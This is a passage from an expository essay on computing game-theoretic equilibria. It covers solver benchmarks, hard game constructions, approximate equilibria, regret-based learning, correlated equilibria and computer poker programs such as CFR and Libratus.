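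Finding an equilibrium quickly also doesn't settle which one to predict, because a game can have many. According to *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024), one game with six actions per player has 75 equilibria. In the six-player tests, an older method sometimes found equilibria in which players randomized among about four of their five actions on average. Each of those games also had an equilibrium in which no player used more than two actions. Economists could therefore forecast quite different behavior depending on which solver they used.

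### Harder test games

In 2005, Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer turned the search for an equilibrium into an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each action gets a variable with two possible values, 0 and 1. One means the player never uses the action, and the other means the action must earn as much as the player's best alternative. If a solver finds that no equilibrium fits the values it has set for some of these variables, it can rule out many supports at once.

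*An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games* (Fearnley, Igwe and Savani, 2015) reports that this method beat Lemke–Howson on GAMUT games with 150 actions per player but lost to the small-support search. Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer suspected that small equilibria gave that search an advantage, so they designed games in which both players use about half of their actions in every equilibrium. With 99 actions, each player has about 5 × 10²⁸ supports of that size. The integer program did far better than the small-support search on these games, but Lemke–Howson did better still.

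Fearnley and colleagues took this criticism further. Apart from games with random or correlated payoffs, every GAMUT type they could use had an equilibrium in single actions. They added contests in which players divide soldiers among several hills, ranking games in which players compete for a prize through costly effort, and other games that usually have no such equilibrium. With a limit of 15 minutes per game, Lemke–Howson solved these shares:

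| Type of game | 100 actions per player | 1,000 actions per player |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random payoffs | 100% | 17% |
| Payoffs with correlation −0.1 | 100% | 4% |
| Payoffs with correlation −0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Ranking games | 100% | 100% |

Support enumeration was impractical for the ranking games because their equilibria use a medium number of actions. But the number of steps the Lemke–Howson algorithm took on these games grew only in proportion to the number of actions. So one algorithm's failure to solve a game is little evidence that the game is hard unless other algorithms fail too.

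The Lemke–Howson algorithm performs much better if it can abandon a long path and restart from a different one. It can begin by dropping any label, and each choice starts a different path. In *Combining local search techniques and path following for bimatrix games*, Gatti, Patrini and colleagues found that some of these paths were short even when the average was very long. Their version abandoned a path after 20 steps and tried another at random. If every path failed, it tried them again with a higher limit.

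They tested it on games with 150 actions per player and a ten-minute limit. It solved every game in 11 of the 12 types that were hard for the ordinary algorithm, taking less than 0.3 seconds on average. In the remaining type, where the correlation was drawn at random between −1 and 1, it solved 80% of the games, compared with 20% for the small-support search and 10% for the integer program.

Approximate solvers can handle larger games. Fearnley and colleagues tested several on games with 2,000 actions per player, or 8 million payoffs. The most accurate method starts with arbitrary mixed strategies and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce how much a player could gain by deviating. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it often found an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of 0.01 or less, although its careful setting ran out of time on 17% of the games. The worst ε was 0.14, well below the theoretical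 guarantee of 0.3393.

However, the method can do almost as badly as that guarantee allows. Fearnley and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find a game with only five actions per player on which the method stopped at 0.3385. A different approximate method reached 0.024 on the same game. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) has since improved the best guarantee slightly, to 1/3.

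### Games that make the path long

Random restarts help only if at least one path is short. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs games in which every Lemke–Howson path is exponentially long. It builds on similar examples that Walter Morris constructed in 1994 for a related kind of path (Savani and von Stengel, 2015).

Each position on a Lemke–Howson path is a pair of corners, one on each of two many-sided shapes called polytopes. Savani and von Stengel chose polytopes with as many corners as possible, about 2.6ⁿ/√*n* for *n* actions per player. A path could still visit only a few of these corners, so the labels also have to be arranged to make it long.

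With four actions per player, each corner can be written as a string of eight digits, with a 1 for every label the corner carries. On these shapes, the 1s always come in runs of even length if the string's ends are joined to form a ring. A step erases a 1, which leaves a run of odd length. Apart from putting the same 1 back, the only way to make every run even again is to add a 1 at the other end of that odd run.

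Row's string starts as 11110000, when Row has not yet put weight on any action, and must reach 00001111. Column's string lists the labels in a slightly different order, with most neighbors swapped. When a step in one string picks up a label, the algorithm must drop that label from the other string, and the swaps keep sending the 1s back the way they came. If the algorithm begins by dropping the first label, Row's string goes through these positions:

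11110000, 01111000, 01101100, 00111100, 00011110, 00110110, 01100110, 01100011, 00110011, 00011011, 00001111

The 1s move to the right, then partly back to the left, then to the right again. Column's string goes through the same sequence of moves in reverse, so the whole path takes 20 steps, compared with four in the version with two actions per player. In larger games, each sequence contains shorter sequences of the same kind. The length of even the shortest path grows at least as fast as 1.43ⁿ, or more than a thousandfold for every 20 extra actions.

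Other algorithms can solve these games easily. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions, so a search that starts with the largest supports finds it on the first try. Savani and von Stengel also made a version in which one player has more actions than the other. Starting with the largest supports no longer finds the equilibrium quickly in this version, and searching through the supports takes exponential time on average.

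The difficulty nearly disappears if an approximate answer is good enough. A few payoffs in these games are enormous, so almost all the others are close to zero after scaling. In the game with 30 actions per player, Fearnley and colleagues found a pair of single actions from which neither player could gain more than about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ by switching. Gatti and colleagues added random noise of up to 10⁻¹⁰ to the payoffs of a 16-action game, and Lemke–Howson then finished in fewer than ten steps. Even the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can remove some of the corners and create a short path.

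No market has payoffs that are exact to ten decimal places, so these games are poor evidence that real players face hard problems. However, Gatti and colleagues point out that, if PPAD is hard, Chen, Deng and Teng's result on noisy games implies there are other games that Lemke–Howson cannot solve quickly and that stay hard when their payoffs change slightly.

Their candidate was games with correlated payoffs. They collected 15 such games, each with 100 actions per player, that the integer program, the small-support search and the random restarts had all failed to solve in ten minutes. Adding noise didn't help. The best approximate method came within about 0.0003 of an equilibrium on average but never found an exact one.

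These games matter more for economics than Savani and von Stengel's do, because nobody designed them to defeat an algorithm. The players' interests only have to be partly opposed, like those of two firms that compete for the same customers but would both lose from a price war. The payoffs are otherwise random, though, and 15 games that particular programs couldn't solve in ten minutes don't prove that the family is intractable. They are still strong evidence that games can be slow to solve without being constructed that way.

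### Structure that shrinks the table

Most of these tests use two players, and the payoff table grows exponentially as players are added. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹⁰ outcomes and 10¹¹ payoffs, which would take up about 800 gigabytes at eight bytes per payoff. If people can describe such a game at all, it must have some structure.

The table below shows how much each structure compresses the ten-player game and whether it also makes an equilibrium easy to find as such games grow.

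| Structure | Numbers needed | Is an equilibrium easy to find? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹¹ | Not in general |
| Symmetric: all players have the same payoffs, which depend on their own action and how many others choose each action | 486,200 | An approximate one is, if the number of actions stays fixed as more players join |
| Network: only three neighbors affect each player | 100,000 | Not in general, even with two actions each, but it is if the players form a line and have two actions each |
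| Each player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player games | 9,000 | Not in general |
| Congestion on 20 roads | 200, plus a list of routes | It is if all drivers have the same start and destination, but not in general |

The symmetric game is so much smaller because the nine other players can divide themselves among ten actions in only 48,620 ways, and each player needs just one payoff for each pairing of such a division with one of their own actions. But a game with a short description can still be hard to solve. The hardness proofs use compact networks of players to do arithmetic, so PPAD-hard games can be very compact.

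Some newer solvers avoid using a payoff table. *Integer Programming Games* (2023) surveys algorithms for games in which each player solves an optimization problem with whole-number choices. For example, two delivery companies might each decide which of 50 customers to serve with a limited number of trucks. Each company has up to 2⁵⁰ choices, but a few constraints describe them all.

*Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) presents an algorithm for solving games of this kind. It splits the possible choices into smaller regions and cuts away points where some player has a better response. The algorithm always finishes if the players have only finitely many different sets of best responses. Preliminary tests include games about packing items into limited space and sending goods through a network. It may still take very long, since even finding one company's best response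 to the other in the delivery example can be NP-hard.

Another approach uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a measure of error. In 2022 Ian Gemp and colleagues published ADIDAS, which applies this to games with many players. It uses a sample of outcomes to estimate how much players could gain by deviating, so it doesn't have to read the whole payoff table. *Available algorithms*, the list of methods in OpenSpiel, a widely used software library for games, marks ADIDAS as only lightly tested.

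### Who simplified the game?

Roughgarden writes that many algorithms for finding equilibria are useful in practice when a problem is small or well structured enough. Defenders of equilibrium can add that the games in economics papers usually are, but often this is because an economist simplified them. Two supermarkets may each set thousands of prices every week, taking account of suppliers, the weather and what the other did last month. In a paper, each might choose one price from a list of 20. A laptop can solve that game immediately, but this doesn't show that the supermarkets' real problem is easy.

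The test sets have the same bias toward games that can be solved. GAMUT generates games from the literature, and researchers have reasons to publish games they can solve. Porter and colleagues noticed this bias in their own results. When Fearnley and colleagues added games with no equilibrium in which every player sticks to a single action, a method that had looked excellent often failed.

The pressure to simplify is even stronger when researchers get a game's payoffs from simulations instead of writing them down. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) surveys this approach. Researchers choose some strategies for a complicated game, simulate how these do against one another, and then look for an equilibrium among them. With ten interchangeable players, ten strategies give 92,378 combinations to simulate, while three give only 66, so it is tempting to leave most strategies out.

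Leaving out even one strategy can ruin the prediction. Suppose an economist modeled rock-paper-scissors but omitted scissors. Paper beats rock, so the only equilibrium of the smaller game has both players always choosing paper. In the real game, a player who chose scissors would beat that strategy every time.

If neither player ever thought of scissors, however, the economist would be right, because the players would be playing the smaller game and its equilibrium would be a sensible forecast of what they do. The best defense of small models is that bounded agents have to simplify too. For example, supermarket managers who consider only whether to match a rival's price, undercut it or ignore it face a game with three actions.

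The defense works only if the economist simplifies the game the same way the players do. If one chain thinks about individual prices while the other thinks about weekly promotions, neither is playing the game in the paper. Players may also change how they simplify when it becomes profitable, as a rock-paper-scissors player would after noticing that the opponent always picks paper.

An economist can check some of this. Company records and interviews may show which options the managers considered, and past choices show whether they ever did something the model leaves out. The economist can also look for an omitted action that would have earned much more against what the rival was doing. If such an action exists and a manager could plausibly think of it, the equilibrium of the small game is a risky forecast, even if it was quick to compute.

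## Is approximate or learned play enough?

Managers who consider only a few of their options may still do almost as well as they could. If neither supermarket chain could gain more than 1% by switching strategies, a defender of equilibrium can predict an ε-Nash equilibrium rather than an exact one. The players might also reach it by learning from past results, without computing it. Both replies work well for two-player zero-sum games. In most other games, approximation and learning make a prediction easier to satisfy but less informative.

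### Sampling an equilibrium

In 2003 Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that every two-player game has an ε-Nash equilibrium with a short description. The proof, which Roughgarden sketches in his lectures, starts from an exact equilibrium. Nobody has to know what it is, since Nash's theorem guarantees that it exists. Some actions are then drawn at random from each player's equilibrium mix, and each player uses the drawn actions equally often.

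With enough draws, every action's payoff against this sample is within ε/2 of its payoff against the original mix. Each action that Row drew was a best response to Column's original mix. Against Column's sample, that action's payoff may be up to ε/2 lower and another action's up to ε/2 higher, so Row can gain at most ε by switching. The same holds for Column.

The chance that one action's payoff is off by more than ε/2 shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, so keeping the error that small for many actions takes few extra draws. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has *n* actions, 12 ln *n*/ε² draws per player are enough. Trying every pair of samples therefore finds an ε-Nash equilibrium, in time of about *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε². This is the approximation algorithm that limited the results on noisy games.

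This helps only in very large games. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 8,300 draws. Each player has more than 10¹³⁷⁵ possible samples of that size but only about 10³⁰¹ supports, so trying every support would be quicker. A more careful calculation lowers the figure to about 1,700 draws, still more than the number of actions. Under the original formula, there are fewer draws than actions only when each player has more than about 11,000 actions.

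Far fewer draws are enough in zero-sum games. According to *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, ln *n*/(2ε²) draws, or about 350 in this example, give a player a strategy within ε of optimal.

### What fast algorithms can guarantee

Algorithms that always finish in polynomial time have much weaker guarantees. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a very simple one that guarantees ε = 1/2:

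1. Row picks any action.
2. Column picks a best response to it.
3. Row finds a best response to Column's action, and splits evenly between it and the action from step 1.

Each player is now best-responding at least half the time, so neither can gain more than half the range of payoffs by switching strategies. In the Heads-and-Tails game, if Row starts with Heads, Column answers with Tails, and Row ends up playing Heads and Tails with equal probability. Row averages 1/2 but could get 1 by always playing Tails. That gain of 1/2 is within the algorithm's guarantee, but "Column always plays Tails" is a bad forecast for a game in which Column plays Heads a third of the time at equilibrium.

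Later algorithms gradually lowered the guarantee to 1/3. Li and Li (2026) reached about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, using OpenAI's Codex to propose the algorithm and develop the proof. With that guarantee, a player could still be giving up almost a third of the range of payoffs. Tests by Fearnley and colleagues showed that practical results are often much better.

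There is probably a limit to how far the guarantee can fall. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein proved that for some fixed ε above zero, any algorithm needs about *n* to the power log *n* steps in the worst case, which nearly matches the sampling algorithm. His proof assumes that End of the Line takes time exponential in the size of its circuits, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), Golowich added a second conjecture and showed that the sampling algorithm remains close to the best possible as ε shrinks toward 1/√*n*.

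Rubinstein's assumption is modeled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard it is to satisfy lists of logical conditions and is now in serious doubt. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted by new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic, but *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim as still under independent review. Even if the algorithms are correct, Rubinstein's assumption may still hold, because the algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent. His assumption already allows for such savings, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

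Deng and colleagues also show that the guarantees become trivial as players are added. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1. Under Rubinstein's assumption, for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm always finds an ε-Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the algorithm may leave 99% of the players able to gain more than ε by switching strategies.

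### Close to equilibrium in payoffs only

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns 100. If only one chooses low, it earns 101 and its rival earns nothing. If both choose low, each earns 1. A firm earns 1 more with the low price whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose low. But when both choose high, neither can gain more than 1 by switching, which is about 1% of the range of payoffs. An economist who predicts an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1% of that range therefore hasn't ruled out either both firms choosing high or both choosing low.

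The approximation weakens the forecast much less in the Heads-and-Tails game. If neither player can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy, both must be within two percentage points of their equilibrium probabilities. So to judge an approximate forecast, an economist needs to know both ε and how much behavior can vary while no player can gain more than ε.

### Learning to have no regrets

A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If Row earned 0.6 per round and the best action, Tails, would have earned 0.7, Row's regret is 0.1.

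A simple rule called exponential weights keeps regret low. Each action *i* starts with a weight *w*ᵢ = 1. After every round, the player updates the weights according to what each action would have earned, *u*ᵢ:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ · e^(η*u*ᵢ)

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. The number η sets how fast the player reacts. In the Heads-and-Tails game with η = 0.1, Row starts by playing Heads with probability 50%. If Column plays Heads, Row's weight on Heads rises to e^0.2, or about 1.22, and Row's probability of playing Heads rises to 55%. If Column then plays Tails, it falls back to about 52%.

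With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, expected regret after *T* rounds is at most √(ln *n*/(2*T*)), whatever the other players do. A player with 50 actions can get it down to 0.01 in about 20,000 rounds, and one with 1,000 actions in about 35,000. These figures apply when players also find out what the actions they didn't use would have earned.

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret brings the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, per round, Row has averaged *v* and each player has regret of at most 0.01. Then no action would have earned Row more than *v* + 0.01 against Column's average mix, and no action by Column would have held Row below *v* − 0.01 against Row's average mix. If both play their average mixes, Row gets at least *v* − 0.01 and can't get more than *v* + 0.01 by deviating, so Row gains at most 0.02 from deviating. The same holds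 for Column. Programmers have used this result to build strong poker programs.

The proof relies on Column's gain being Row's loss. Without that, average strategies may not form an equilibrium, even when neither player has any regret. Suppose the friends who choose between restaurants alternate, eating Italian one night and Thai the next. Each averages 1.5 and would have averaged at most 1 by always going to the same place, so neither has any regret. Each goes to each restaurant half the time, but these average strategies are not an equilibrium. If both friends chose independently with those odds, each would average 0.75, and either could get 1 by always going to their favorite. The friends do well only because they coordinate, which their average strategies don't capture.

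### Recommendations from a mediator

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator can coordinate players by drawing a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately telling each player their part. Every player wants to comply after seeing their recommendation, provided the others do.

Suppose the mediator in a Hawk–Dove game chooses Hawk–Dove, Dove–Hawk and Dove–Dove equally often. A player told "Hawk" knows the other was told "Dove" and complies, because Hawk earns 2 against a Dove and Dove earns only 1. A player told "Dove" knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told either. Both moves then average 1/2 (Dove earns 1 against a Dove and 0 against a Hawk, while Hawk earns 2 and −1), so this player has no reason to disobey. No mixture of Nash equilibria sometimes produces Dove–Dove without also sometimes producing Hawk–Hawk.

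In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator's recommendation before they see it, and those who refuse must choose an action without it. Regret similarly compares a player's past play with a single fixed action, so when all players have low regret, their joint history is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, even without an actual mediator.

This weaker condition allows some foolish behavior. Suppose each friend can also take a taxi to the Italian restaurant, which costs 0.5 and is no better than walking. They toss a coin each night. On heads both take the taxi, and on tails both walk to the Thai restaurant. Each averages 1.25, and neither could average more than 1 by ignoring the coin and always doing the same thing. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though taking the taxi is never sensible. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because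 a friend who sees heads would do better by walking to the Italian restaurant.

To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need low swap regret. A player's swap regret is how much more they would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, such as walking each time they took the taxi. The difference between swap regret and ordinary regret can matter to regulators. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that pricing algorithms with low ordinary regret can still behave collusively, and cite work that uses swap regret to limit this.

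### How hard are correlated equilibria to find?

When a game's payoff table is written out, a linear program can quickly find a correlated equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended this in 2008 to many games with too many players for a table, as long as each player has a manageable number of actions. Nash equilibria are much harder to find in such games. Rubinstein proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in games with many players is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, even if each player has only two actions and interacts with at most three others.

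The advantage is less clear when each player has an enormous number of strategies, as in a card game where a strategy must cover every possible hand. Earlier methods for reducing swap regret took too long in such games. In 2024 Dagan and colleagues, and separately Peng and Rubinstein, published methods that find an approximate correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy, but their running time grows very fast as the accuracy improves.

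Anagnostides and colleagues have proved that finding a sufficiently accurate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in some games with large strategy sets, if the mediator's list of recommendations must be of manageable length. In one of their games, each player picks a point in a high-dimensional cube. The first player wants to be close to the second player's point, and the second wants to be close to the point where a continuous function *f* sends the first player's point. At a Nash equilibrium, both choose a point that *f* doesn't move, which is hard to find. They combine copies of this game in which *f* moves points by different amounts, and show that even if the mediator recommends several points, there must be at least one that *f* barely moves.

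It is not known whether card games are this hard. A draft by Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, shows that in games where players move in turn and remember what they knew and did, finding an exact correlated equilibrium is no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD. With two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list of recommendations must stay below certain limits. Its difficulty without those limits remains an open question.

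### Players who know only their own payoffs

Learning in real life is also hard because players usually don't know each other's payoffs. In an uncoupled learning rule, such as exponential weights, each player chooses using only their own payoffs and what everyone has done so far.

The proof Nisan was commenting on, by Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein, shows that such rules are slow in some two-player games because of the communication required. In each round, the players see only which actions they chose, and naming one of *n* actions takes about log *n* bits. But to find an ε-Nash equilibrium in these games, they must exchange at least *n*ᶜ bits, where *c* is a positive constant. Göös and Rubinstein later raised this bound to nearly *n*², roughly as much as sending an entire payoff table. In zero-sum games, by comparison, the number of rounds exponential weights needs grows only like log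 *n*.

Unlike the PPAD results, this theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It would apply even to players with unlimited computing power, because they lack information. Someone who knew both payoff tables could remove the obstacle by announcing a sampled equilibrium, which takes only about (log *n*)²/ε² bits.

Uncoupled players can do better when nobody has much influence. *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (Goldberg, Marmolejo-Cossío and Wu, 2016) considers *n* players with two actions each, where no player can change another's payoff by more than 1/*n*. If each player follows a randomized rule that uses only their own payoffs, they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε close to 1/8 in a number of rounds that grows like log *n*. Large crowds of commuters or small traders may fit this description, although a gain of about 1/8 from switching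 actions is still large.

### Predicting from learned play

Predicting a coarse correlated equilibrium assumes only that players reach low regret, which is much easier than reaching a Nash equilibrium. But most games have far too many coarse correlated equilibria for this to narrow down play much. If the two friends always eat together, their history is a coarse correlated equilibrium whatever fraction of nights they eat Italian. The prediction also concerns only the history as a whole. According to Quanta Magazine, play may resemble one correlated equilibrium after 100 rounds and a different one after 1,000, and no single round has to look like either.

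Sometimes an economist only needs to know how well the group does. The price of anarchy measures how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best possible outcome, and for some games the same bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a road takes *z* minutes when *z* drivers use it, so together they spend *z*² minutes on it. Let *y* be the number of drivers who use it in the plan that minimizes total travel time.

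Say a road takes one minute per driver on it, with *z* drivers now and *y* in the best plan. If one driver switched to their route in the best plan, each road on it would take at most *z* + 1 minutes. Over all drivers, that adds up to at most *y*(*z* + 1) minutes for each road, which for whole numbers is never more than (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*². Drivers without regret spend no more time on average than they would have spent on their planned routes. Their average total is therefore at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of their own, so it can't exceed 2.5 times the best total. If the best plan takes 1,000 hours, these drivers take at most 2,500. The proof works even if traffic never settles, but it doesn't predict traffic on any particular road, and many games have no useful bound of this kind.

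An economist who needs to know what players will do next can try to predict the learning process. Suppose both players in the Heads-and-Tails game start by playing Heads with probability 0.50, see each other's probabilities, and follow exponential weights in very small steps. Row first moves toward Heads, so Column moves toward Tails, and then Row moves back toward Tails. A calculation shows that their probabilities repeat this loop forever. Row's probability of Heads swings between about 0.30 and 0.70, and Column's between about 0.19 and 0.50.

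Over a loop, the players' average probabilities are exactly those of the equilibrium, 1/2 for Row and 1/3 for Column. Row ends the loop with the same probability it started with, so Heads and Tails must have been equally good for Row on average, which requires Column to average 1/3. The same reasoning gives Row's 1/2. But on most days at least one player is away from equilibrium, and if the players adjust in larger steps of a fixed size, their probabilities spiral outward.

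In other games even the averages don't settle. An older rule, fictitious play, has each player best-respond to how often the opponent has used each action so far. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a version of rock-paper-scissors in which this never converges. Each player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie. Suppose Row starts with Rock and Column with Scissors, and each switches only when another action is strictly better. They play the first pair of actions for 1 round, the next for 2, and the ones after that for 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29. The runs keep getting longer because recent play has to outweigh a longer history before either player switches. The players also never tie, so their payoffs total 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the game's only equilibrium.

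A computer can easily simulate these rules round by round without finding an equilibrium, but the economist has to know which rule the players follow. In the Heads-and-Tails game, fictitious play and exponential weights differ from day to day but lead to the same long-run frequencies, so an economist who doesn't know which one the players use can forecast the frequencies but not the next move.

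## What does solving poker show?

Low-regret learning has had its greatest practical success in poker. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so linear programming can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree (the diagram of every possible deal and bet). The game is hard to solve because the tree is enormous, not because the problem is hard in the PPAD sense. Bowling, Burch and colleagues recall in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that in 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Less than 20 years later, a computer had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player version of the game.

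### Three cards and a bluff

In 1950 Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means passing without betting. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. After a bet, the other player must call by matching it or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

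This is one equilibrium:

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| King | Bets | Bets after a check, calls a bet |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet 2/3 of the time | Checks after a check, calls a bet 1/3 of the time |
| Jack | Bets 1/3 of the time, otherwise checks and folds to a bet | Bets 1/3 of the time after a check, folds to a bet |

Betting with a Jack is a bluff, since a Jack can win only if the opponent folds. If the first player never bluffed, a second player with a Queen would fold to every bet, and the first player would win less with a King. With the right amount of bluffing, a second player with a Queen does equally well on average by calling or folding. Calling wins 2 chips against a Jack and loses 2 against a King, while folding always loses 1, so the two are equal when one bet in four is a bluff. The first player achieves this by betting every King and a third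 of Jacks.

The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. In other equilibria, the first player bluffs less often but has the same average loss, because a player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

A player in Kuhn's game can face six situations with two options in each, so each player has 64 complete plans. The number of plans rises very quickly in larger games. Leduc hold'em, a research game with only six cards, has 288 situations and more than 10⁸⁶ plans. But Bowling and colleagues explain that a linear program can use a probability for each sequence of a player's own actions instead of one for each plan. The number of sequences grows only in proportion to the number of situations.

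### Counterfactual regret minimization

Even this linear program needs too much memory for the games people play. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a learning method that needs much less, called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A program plays both sides and keeps a separate record for each decision point, meaning everything the player to move knows about the cards and the betting so far. It works like this:

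1. At every decision point, start by choosing each action with equal probability.
2. Work out what each action *a* would earn on average if both players followed their current strategies afterwards. Weight this by the probability that the cards and the opponent would lead to this point if the player were trying to reach it.
3. Subtract what the current mix earns there, and add the difference to the action's running total, *R*(*a*).
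4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals: *p*(*a*) = max(*R*(*a*), 0) / Σ_b max(*R*(*b*), 0). If no total is positive, choose with equal probability again.
5. After many rounds, output each player's average strategy.

For example, a first player who holds a Jack in Kuhn's game can open by betting or checking. In round one, everyone acts at random. A bet loses 0.5 chips on average, because the opponent calls half the time. A check loses 1.25, partly because the player sometimes calls a later bet with a card that cannot win. Mixing the two evenly loses 0.875, so the running totals are +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking (leaving out a constant factor for the chance of the deal).

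In round two, the player therefore always bets with a Jack. But the opponent has learned to call with a King or a Queen, so every bet loses 2, while checking and then folding would lose 1. Betting stays at +0.375 and checking rises by 1 to +0.625, so in round three the player bluffs 37.5% of the time. The frequency keeps changing, but its average settles between zero and one-third, the range of bluffing rates at equilibrium.

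The method works because a player's regret over the whole game can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. If a player has *N* decision points with at most *A* actions each, and payoffs span a range *D*, then average regret after *T* rounds is at most

*D* · *N* · √*A* / √*T*.

In a zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. The program needs four times as many rounds to halve the upper bound on its error.

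This guarantee is very loose. In Kuhn's game, the bound takes about 11.5 million rounds to fall to 0.01 chips. In full-scale poker, the bound after any feasible number of rounds is billions of times more than a player could lose in a hand. So the theorem shows that the method eventually works, but researchers have to measure whether it has worked after a given number of rounds.

### A solved game

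In Texas hold'em, the most popular kind of poker, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Heads-up limit hold'em is the version with two players and fixed bet sizes. It has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after merging equivalent ones, such as those that differ only by swapping two suits.

Bowling and colleagues solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em in 2015 with a variant called CFR+, which never lets a running total fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on is played again as soon as it proves useful. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the computation used 4,800 processors for 68 days, or about 900 years of work for a single processor. It went through the whole game 1,579 times and filled 10.9 terabytes of disk space, even with heavy compression.

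Bowling and colleagues checked the result by calculating the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from it beyond the value of the game. It was just under 0.001 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind, because luck matters so much in poker.

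The calculation also settled an old question about the value of the dealer's position, which is between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand.

### Winning is not the same as being close

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The two-player version used in computer competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to visit. The best programs of 2016 instead used a smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They found an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game and treated every real situation as the most similar one in it.

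In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested how close this came to equilibrium. They couldn't compute a perfect opponent, so they built a simple one that could look up the program's strategy. After each of the program's actions, the opponent updated the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then chose the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. A perfect opponent would win at least as much, so the simple opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

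All four competition programs tested were exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, whereas a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75. Two of these programs had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in their matches. The third-placed program was the least exploitable of the four, although the second-placed one had beaten it. A good tournament record was therefore almost no evidence that a program was near equilibrium.

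Most of the damage came from grouping hands together, but limiting the bet sizes also did harm. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but planned for only two bet sizes, the pot and all of a player's chips. A perfect opponent restricted to those sizes could win only 0.09 big blinds per hand, but the simple opponent won 2.4 when it used other sizes. Leaving out bet sizes is the same mistake as solving rock-paper-scissors without scissors, but the program's designers had no choice because the full game was too big.

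Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program that partly got around this. During a hand, it computed a much finer solution for the situation it had reached, and made sure this solution fitted its plan for the rest of the game. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. It beat each of them, and won 0.147 big blinds per hand overall. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, the program's techniques used no data on human play.

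The match is strong evidence that Libratus played better than the four professionals. But the professionals couldn't look up its strategy, as Lisý and Bowling's opponent could, so the result doesn't show how much a perfect opponent would have won.

### Stratego, hidden chess and Generals.io

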